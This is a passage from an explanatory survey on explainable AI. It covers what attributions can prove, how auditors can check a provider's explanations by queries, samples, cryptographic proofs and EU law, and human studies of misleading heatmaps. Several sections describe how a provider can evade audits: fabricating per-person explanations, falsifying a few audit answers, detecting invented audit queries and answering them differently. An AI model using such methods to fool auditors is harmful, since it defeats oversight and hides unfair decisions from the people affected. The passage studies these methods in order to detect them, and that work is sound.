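The gradient then gives the right direction for every change smaller than $2|f'(x_0)|/\beta$. For $f(x) = x^2 - x$, the slope changes by 2 per unit, so $\beta = 2$ and the limit at $x = 1$ is 1, which is where the gradient's prediction failed above. A user who knows $\beta$ can work out this limit in advance.

For SHAP, a user who knows a limit on a tree's depth can use the score to rule out some combinations of outputs that would otherwise be possible. Suppose that $x$ is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, that a tree's output at $x = 0.2$ is 0, and that the score there is $-0.3$, so the tree's average output is 0.3. If the tree has only one threshold, its output can't be 1 at both 0.4 and 0.9, because it would then be 1 everywhere from 0.4 upwards and the average would be at least 0.6. A tree with unlimited thresholds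 could still output 1 in two tiny regions around 0.4 and 0.9.

A depth limit can be too loose to help in practice. A tree of depth 20 can have 1,048,576 final regions, and the proof relies on a sample large enough to use them all. "Informative" also requires only a probability above zero, which could be extremely small. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as a minimum requirement for a useful explanation, and their definition doesn't show how a person could extract the information.

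Another option is to attach a guarantee to the explanation. A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius around the record and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. A counterfactual explanation becomes informative if it shows the closest possible record with a different decision, because every closer record must then have the original decision. Practical search methods usually find a nearby record but don't prove that it is the closest. Without that proof, the user of a complex model learns only about that record.

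The proofs all concern tabular data, and they hold even when the provider is honest and calculates every explanation exactly. Günther and colleagues leave text and other kinds of input for later research. Telling the user about a known limit on the model's complexity can supply the information missing from the scores, but presenting the scores more clearly can't.

### Rankings of correlated features

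People often use attributions to rank a model's inputs by importance. But models that behave almost identically can have different explanations.

Suppose a model computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are closely correlated measurements. Swapping the weights gives $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. If the measurements differ by 0.1 for some person, the two predictions differ by only 0.08. But the more important input has changed from $x_1$ to $x_2$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if two features are interchangeable in the population, swapping them produces an equally accurate model with the two importance scores exchanged.

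They consider three requirements for a ranking of features:

- It should agree with each model's own scores.
- It should stay the same when someone retrains the model.
- It should put every pair of features in order, without ties.

No ranking can meet all of these if two accurate models order a pair of features differently. A fixed ranking has to put one of the two ahead, so it contradicts the model in which the other scores higher. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

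Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, independently retrained models rank them in opposite orders half the time, and the researchers measured 48% for one pair in a breast cancer dataset. Their estimates of how much one feature dominates another are less reliable. For a correlation of 0.9, their idealised theory of gradient-boosted trees predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratio in experiments was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

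Heatmaps can vary between training runs too. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained from different random starting points all performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

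One remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and accept ties. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging over at least 25 models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements accurate models tend to use. But a regulator has to judge the particular model a company uses, and the average may hide that model's reliance on a sensitive feature. The regulator's ranking should therefore come from the deployed model, even if retraining would change the ranking. The company could still carry out the soft manipulation described earlier by retraining until a sensitive feature ranked below a correlated one.

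## What can an outsider check who may only query the model?

An outsider who can only query a model can sometimes prove that an explanation is false, but can rarely confirm that it is true. For example, someone who applies for a loan online sends their data to a company's server and receives a decision and an explanation that the company may have made up.

### The bouncer's excuse

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. That is illegal, so he gives another reason, such as their white shoes. A rejected guest can confirm that he is wearing white shoes and that the bouncer refused him. But the explanation also implies that the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes, and the guest can't check that from his own case.

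The same trick works for any classifier. Suppose a record consists of legitimate features $x_l$ and features $x_d$ that the provider doesn't want to admit using, and that the real decision is $C(x_l, x_d)$. After making the decision, the provider invents another classifier $C'$ that uses only the legitimate features and agrees with the real one for this person:

$$C'(x_l) = C(x_l, x_d).$$

The provider then explains $C'$ instead of $C$. The explanation fits the person and the decision and mentions no forbidden feature. A suitable $C'$ always exists because it has to agree with $C$ on only one record. If the decision is yes or no, half of all classifiers that use only legitimate features agree with $C$ on that record. The user therefore can't tell from a single explanation whether it describes the real classifier.

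### Contradictions between answers

A dishonest provider invents a new classifier for each person, so its answers to different people may contradict each other. For example, if a bouncer refuses someone for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else who is wearing them, the shoes weren't the real reason for the refusal.

Le Merrer and Trédan define an *incoherent pair* as two records with the same legitimate features but different decisions. A classifier that uses only legitimate features can't produce such a pair, so finding one proves that the provider uses something it doesn't admit to. Any classifier that depends on hidden features has at least one incoherent pair, because otherwise changing those features would never change a decision. Querying every possible record would therefore reveal any hidden dependence, but real models have far too many possible records for that.

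To see how long a search might take, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, age, sex and marital status, and being a foreigner as the hidden features. Replacing all of these with another customer's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. If each attempt has an independent 4.25% chance of success, 107 attempts give a 99% chance of finding a pair. At 0.27%, it takes 1,704 attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555. A regulator could make that many queries, but a company might block a customer who submitted hundreds of invented applications.

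Finding no incoherent pair doesn't prove that a model is fair. The search can easily miss rare discrimination, and it can't detect discrimination through a legitimate feature. If a bank uses home addresses as a substitute for ethnicity, two applicants who differ only in ethnicity will get the same decision.

The white-shoes argument also applies only if the explanation makes a claim about other people. A SHAP score describes a single record, so a decision about someone else can't contradict it in the same way.

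### Pooling decisions and explanations

Many users together can compare more decisions and explanations than one user can. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who collects a random sample of people's records, with the decisions and explanations they received, and checks whether the explanations agree with the decisions.

In their framework, an explanation for a record $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around the record and a simple rule $g_x$ that should agree with the model $f$ inside the region. For example, a job applicant might learn from the Anchors method that the company invites almost everyone between 30 and 40 with at least five years' experience. The region is the set of people who fit this description, and the rule is "invite". A gradient implies a linear rule that holds close to the record, but it doesn't specify how far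 the region extends.

The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\big].$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss is at least that high:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\big[L(x) \ge \gamma\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, this is the share of explanations that are wrong for at least 10% of the people they cover. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because an average could be the same whether a few explanations are terrible or many are mediocre.

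The auditor can test an explanation only against other people in its region. The number of records needed therefore depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the error the auditor tolerates in the threshold, as a fraction of $\gamma$, let $\varepsilon_2$ be the error tolerated in the estimated share, and let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of the two. For almost any population and any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third whenever the number of records satisfies

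$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\varepsilon$, the required number of records therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that, with high probability, gives an accurate estimate from about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

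records, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If every region contains at least 1% of the population, and $\gamma$ and both tolerances are 0.1, this comes to about a million. If the smallest region contains one person in a million, it comes to about ten billion.

### Why small regions leave nothing to compare

Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the features are independent and each explanation covers, for every feature, a range containing half the population. With two features, the region contains a quarter of the population, and each further feature halves that share. An auditor who has collected 10,000 decisions and explanations can then expect the following:

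| Features | Share of the population in a region | Other collected records in a region, on average | Explanations the auditor can compare with at least one other decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2,500 | All |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | Nearly all |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 | About 95 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.00001 | Probably none |

With 30 features, the company could invent every explanation and the auditor would probably find nothing to contradict them.

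These regions are large, since each covers half the population on every feature. Explanations of complicated models may need much smaller ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an artificial example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres of almost the same radius. The model refuses everyone on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. A linear rule can't follow the curved boundary across a large region, and a small region contains hardly any data. For a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region, or the region contains at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one record in a billion.

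Real data are usually less spread out, because their features are related. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check Anchors explanations for tables with few features. For photographs, they expect the regions to be extremely small, since we can learn little from a heatmap of one photograph about how the model classifies another. They argue this from examples, without measuring it.

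SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods, doesn't fit the framework, because its scores come with neither a region nor a rule. The bounds therefore don't apply to it, but an auditor can't use this check on it either.

Passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. The manipulated weights that hid the use of gender in the earlier bank example would pass, because they agree with all the bank's decisions and have a local loss of zero.

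### Choosing the queries

The auditor in this framework has to work with a random sample. With real query access, they could instead submit applications that fall within an explanation's region and count how often the rule is wrong. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, propose this for checking Anchors. If the auditor draws $n$ records from the region, the probability that the measured share of correct decisions is off by $\Delta$ or more is at most

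$$2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}.$$

To measure it to within five percentage points with 99% confidence, 1,060 queries are enough, however small the region is.

This check requires the auditor to know what realistic records in the region look like. The provider may also detect invented records and treat them differently, as the manipulated models that fooled LIME and SHAP did. The 1,060 queries check only one explanation.

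An auditor who wants to know whether gender affects the decisions can sometimes use fewer queries by ignoring the explanations. Suppose changing the gender on an application would change the decision for 5% of applicants. Submitting 90 random applications twice, once for each gender, gives a 99% chance of finding at least one such applicant. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend this simpler test over using and verifying Anchors explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

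### Knowing the kind of model

*XAudit* examines how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a particular feature ever affects a model's decision. Explanations can save many queries if the provider is truthful and the auditor knows what kind of model the provider uses.

For a linear classifier, one query can be enough to show which features matter if the provider also returns the closest record with the opposite decision. Suppose a bank approves applicants when $3x_1 + 4x_2$ exceeds 10, and the auditor asks about an applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. The closest approved record is just beyond $(1.2, 1.6)$. The shortest path to a straight boundary is at right angles to it, so the changes in the two values have the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4. Both values changed, so both features matter. If the bank ignored $x_2$, the closest approved record would still have $x_2 = 0$.

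Anchors may not help the auditor at all, because a truthful explanation can cover only records on the side of the applicant away from the decision boundary. The auditor then learns nothing new about where the boundary is. In experiments with more typical regions, though, anchors considerably reduced the number of queries needed, by more than half on one dataset about incomes.

For a decision tree, the provider can explain a decision by listing the tests that led to it. If the feature the auditor is checking for appears in the list, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. Otherwise the auditor changes the input so that it fails one of the listed tests and reaches another branch. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues found that it usually took far fewer queries.

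| Data | Tests and outcomes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card defaults | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Knowing the model class helps less if the class is very broad. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible classes, no strategy for choosing queries beats uniform random sampling when testing whether a model treats two groups equally. An auditor who knows only that the provider uses a large neural network may therefore gain nothing by choosing queries strategically.

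These savings also disappear if the provider lies. If all its answers come from a different model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries.

### False decisions

Checking explanations against decisions doesn't help if the provider falsifies the decisions too. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) mention a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. The company then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than there were.

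A provider may need to falsify very few answers. Suppose a regulator compares approval rates for two groups of 200 people. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers out of 400 can hide a difference of one point. The regulator could include 50 control queries whose real answers it already knows, but the chance of catching one of the two false answers would be only about 22%, even if the provider couldn't recognise the controls.

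Godinot and colleagues propose that the regulator make the provider answer a much larger set of queries, and use a cryptographic method to retrieve only some of the answers. The provider can't tell which ones the regulator retrieved, so to be confident of passing the audit it has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

An auditor can also compare the provider's answers with records whose correct labels the auditor already knows, and become suspicious if there are too many mistakes. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that this check is useless if the provider knows what the auditor will accept, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor therefore has to keep the labelled data secret.

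Even secret data may not be enough for an auditor to detect unfairness. In experiments with up to 5,000 queries, enough queries left a provider unable to hide any unfairness in a model that recognised whether celebrities were smiling. The other tasks shown were predicting another attribute of the photographs and predicting whether people had a job. In these, the provider could still hide some unfairness at every number of queries tested. Models make few mistakes on an easy task, so a provider's false answers stand out, but on a harder task they look like ordinary mistakes.

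A provider can also switch to another model after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* finds that more queries and a stricter fairness requirement reduce the opportunity for this but don't eliminate it.

### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give an independent auditor more access, perhaps to the model's weights or even its training data. An auditor with the weights can calculate the explanations itself, so the provider can't invent them. But the provider could still have altered the model to give misleading explanations. The training data would help the auditor check for this, for example by retraining the model and comparing the results.

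Companies often keep their models' weights as trade secrets. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a customer check how a company computed an explanation without seeing the weights. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the company can't later find other weights that match it. With each decision, the company sends a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the company followed the agreed method and used the committed weights for both the decision and the explanation.

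A dishonest company could choose the random changes that LIME makes to a record to produce a convenient explanation. To prevent this, the company and the customer each contribute a random number, and the sum, which neither can choose alone, determines the changes.

In tests, the company needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a standard LIME explanation, and the customer needed 0.12 seconds to check it. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each, and the customers' records had between 14 and 23 features. The tests don't show whether the method would be practical for a large image classifier.

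The proof prevents the bouncer's trick, in which the company explains a classifier it invented for one customer. It also stops the company from using different models for different customers, as long as they all check their proofs against the same commitment.

But the proof doesn't show that the explanation represents the model fairly. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, a company can train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. If it commits to such a model, every misleading explanation will come with a valid proof. They suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. Even that might not expose soft manipulation, because a company that picks the most convenient of many models may have trained each of them honestly.

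### What European law requires

European law entitles people to explanations of some automated decisions, but does little to help them check those explanations. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page) covers decisions that are based on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention access to the model or any right to query it.

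The explanation has to come from the *deployer*, the organisation that used the system, which may not have built it. The developer has to prepare technical documentation, which covers the system's design, logic and parameters, according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). Article 13 also requires the developer to give the deployer information about the system. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that this information should state the limitations of any explanations, and that deployers could use it when they write their own explanations. If the developer's information is misleading, an honest deployer may pass the mistake on.

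Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment postponed until December 2027 the main duties for the systems that Article 86 covers. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

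The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision in many cases. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about a judgment, describes how an Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court ruled that the company responsible for the score must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand how it used their data. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says that a higher income would have changed the decision, an outsider can test this with a single query.

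In this case, the information the company provided contradicted the customer's actual rating, according to the Advocate General's opinion (published on BAILII). The Austrian court thought that people should be able to find out whether the logic a company discloses is the logic it used. When a company claims that the necessary information is a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which can then check things the customer can't and decides how much the customer may see.

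## Are people misled in practice?

False explanations can mislead people, but the clearest experiment used written rules rather than pictures. Most of the experiments with pictures used ones that nobody had falsified. People could use the pictures to predict some of a network's behaviour, but they often failed to recognise a faulty model from accurate pictures of it.

Some of these experiments measure whether people can predict a model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the term *explanation utility* for how much more often people predict correctly when they have the explanation. Other experiments measure whether people notice that a model is faulty, or whether they trust it more than they should. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. For example, a doctor who knows that a model answers "pneumonia"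 for every patient over 80 can predict those answers perfectly and still rely on them too much.

### Predicting a unit's activation

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of units inside Inception-V1. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

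In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with natural images. Without reference images, they were close to 50%, so feature visualizations improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. Natural images also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and others. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how publications often present a unit, accuracy fell to 65% with a feature visualization and 73% with a natural image.

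Supporters of feature visualization could reply that its real advantage is separating causes from coincidences, as Olah and colleagues claimed. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit in the network, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should expect it to respond less when the square covers the head.

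Participants were right 67% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% of the time without any reference images. Even 60% was better than chance, perhaps because participants could guess which part of a photograph mattered. Accuracy was also 66% to 67% with natural images, with a mixture of natural images and feature visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important part. Feature visualizations helped a little, but there was no sign in this experiment that they reveal causes better than photographs do.

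Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and for every network people did better with natural images than with feature visualizations.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Until then, participants had chosen between the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in the whole dataset. Now the strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so in a set of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with feature visualizations and also fell sharply with natural images. The researchers consider the harder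 task fair because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top.

### Why people can beat chance despite the theorems

These scores are compatible with Theorem 2 of Geirhos and colleagues, under which any way of reading a unit's highest and lowest points gives a wrong answer for some function with the same display. The participants needed only a method that worked for most of the tested units, on photographs from the extremes. Choosing the photograph that looks more like the reference images is such a method, even though it would fail on other units with the same pictures.

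The mirrored units described earlier have the same pictures but reversed activations, so someone who scores 82% with feature visualizations would be right only 18% of the time on them. A developer can build something similar, such as the feather unit with the donut visualization. If the two-photograph task paired feathers with a street, the visualization would be little help, because neither photograph looks like a donut. If it paired feathers with donuts, people would probably choose the donuts and be wrong. The experiments above all used networks that nobody had manipulated, so they can't show how people would do on such units.

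Users also can't tell from an average score which pictures they are reading correctly. Accuracy differed considerably between units and was somewhat higher for those whose gradients changed direction less during the search. Units that people found easy to predict in the first task weren't necessarily easy in the harder one, so an auditor can't assume that an unusually clear picture is a good guide to weaker activations.

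People's agreement about a picture is even weaker evidence. When Zhou and colleagues tested newer visualization methods, raters described what each set of images had in common, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. This shows whether a picture is clear, but people can agree about a planted picture too. Anyone who looked at the manipulated weapon detector's visualization would probably have recognised a penguin.

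### Noticing a faulty model

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built faulty models by adding a signal, such as a text tag or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time. They did not manipulate the explanations.

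The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal. SmoothGrad provided the heatmaps. Another method, TCAV, measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names. A third showed the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The median ratings were as follows:

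| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps significantly lowered participants' rating of the faulty model, from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants did not reject the model. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV works only if the user already suspects the right concept.

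Although a tag is easy to see, a warning didn't make the heatmaps more useful, perhaps because heatmaps can highlight a tag even when the model ignores it. For dog-breed classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues compared the SmoothGrad heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.76 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for the model that didn't, so a user could hardly tell from the heatmaps which model was which.

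*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic argument that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. But its scores evaluate the explanation methods themselves, and a difference between explanations helps only if people notice it and know what it means.

### Heatmaps as a warning in medicine

Doctors sometimes receive specific advice about when to distrust a model. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, the researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused on areas beyond the tumour's edge. This advice helps only if predictions with such heatmaps are wrong more often than others.

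Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined a similar idea using chest X-rays. They trained two networks on data from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. When the networks reported a finding, they were wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site. The researchers then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

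If this measure were a good warning, correct findings would usually score higher than wrong ones. For one common kind of heatmap, the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 0.484 and 0.618, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on the model's own confidence did better, at 0.607 to 0.685. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping everything.

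No doctors took part, and the measure is crude, because a heatmap that highlights the wrong lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might spot errors that the measure misses. But the heatmaps also often highlighted the wrong place. For findings at Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point fell in the correct area at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

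### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The largest of these medical experiments with human participants is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

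They then saw predictions from ordinary models and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps for the biased models that highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in older patients, so these heatmaps exposed the fault instead of hiding it.

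| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | $-11.3$ percentage points | $-9.1$ percentage points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from $-2.7$ to 7.2, so the trial doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless. They might have lowered accuracy slightly, or prevented more than half of the harm caused by the biased models.

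Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. The clinicians followed the model even though the heatmaps showed the problem, which is a different failure from being misled by a manipulated picture. They were answering a web survey rather than treating patients, and they were younger than clinicians in general. Specialists who read X-rays every day might have understood the heatmaps better.

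Wrong advice from an AI has a strong effect even without a heatmap. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A heatmap meant to protect people has to overcome this tendency to follow the model's answer.

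Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

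In another of those eight studies, 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high ratings for clarity and trust. Studies in this area often collect such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for instance, asked 65 graduate students whether a heatmap made them trust a classification. But high trust is good only if the model is trustworthy, which a rating alone can't show.

### Trusting a model because of a false explanation

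To find out whether trust is misplaced, researchers need to know whether people would still trust the model if they could see how it works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured this directly. They built a classifier from readable if-then rules, some of which used race and gender, to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which information such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most clearly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then wrote explanations of the classifier, also as if-then rules, that included or left out these features. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to use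 it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these features | 70% |
| An explanation with the wanted features but not race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same answer as the classifier for at least 97% of defendants in a test set, and the students saw these figures. An explanation can leave out race and still match the classifier because other features are correlated with race. Misleading the students didn't require altering the model, and a warning that the explanations showed only correlations didn't prevent the effect.

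Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may reflect the answers of one or two people. The gap between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance, and the students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender.

Another six students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask, but the group was tiny, and the tool gave accurate answers, which a dishonest developer's tool might not.

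A picture that hides an objectionable feature might well have the same effect. A heatmap or effect plot that makes gender look unimportant reassures the user in the same way as a list of rules without gender. But the effect could be weaker, because people have to interpret a picture, whereas a rule names the features it uses. To find out, researchers could show auditors manipulated and unmanipulated versions of the same model and compare their verdicts.

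*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes fairly close to testing whether people are misled in practice. In ten cases, clinicians received a suggested insulin dose with an explanation they did not know was false. The researchers made these explanations by randomly shuffling the features and their contributions, and experts checked that none matched a plausible clinical situation. The test therefore concerns explanations that a careful clinician could recognise as wrong, whereas a developer who wanted to deceive people would choose plausible ones.

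### Has any developer done this?

Researchers made the manipulated feature visualizations, heatmaps and effect plots described above as demonstrations, and none comes from a developer caught deceiving users. Geirhos and colleagues accept that their scenario of a startup deceiving a regulator "may rarely be plausible". They also considered whether publishing their methods would help dishonest developers, and concluded that the risk is lower if the methods are public, because an auditor who takes visualizations at face value is easier to fool.

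Other parts of the scenario have happened. Real models have hidden faults. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Companies have also given outsiders misleading information in other forms, as in the Austrian credit case and in Reuters's report about Meta's search results.

Manipulated pictures would be harder to discover than either of these. In the Austrian case, a court could compare the company's account with the customer's actual rating. A well-made manipulation leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged and produces an ordinary-looking picture, so users have little reason to complain and auditors little reason to look further. Even if nobody reported a case, that would be weak evidence that developers don't do it.
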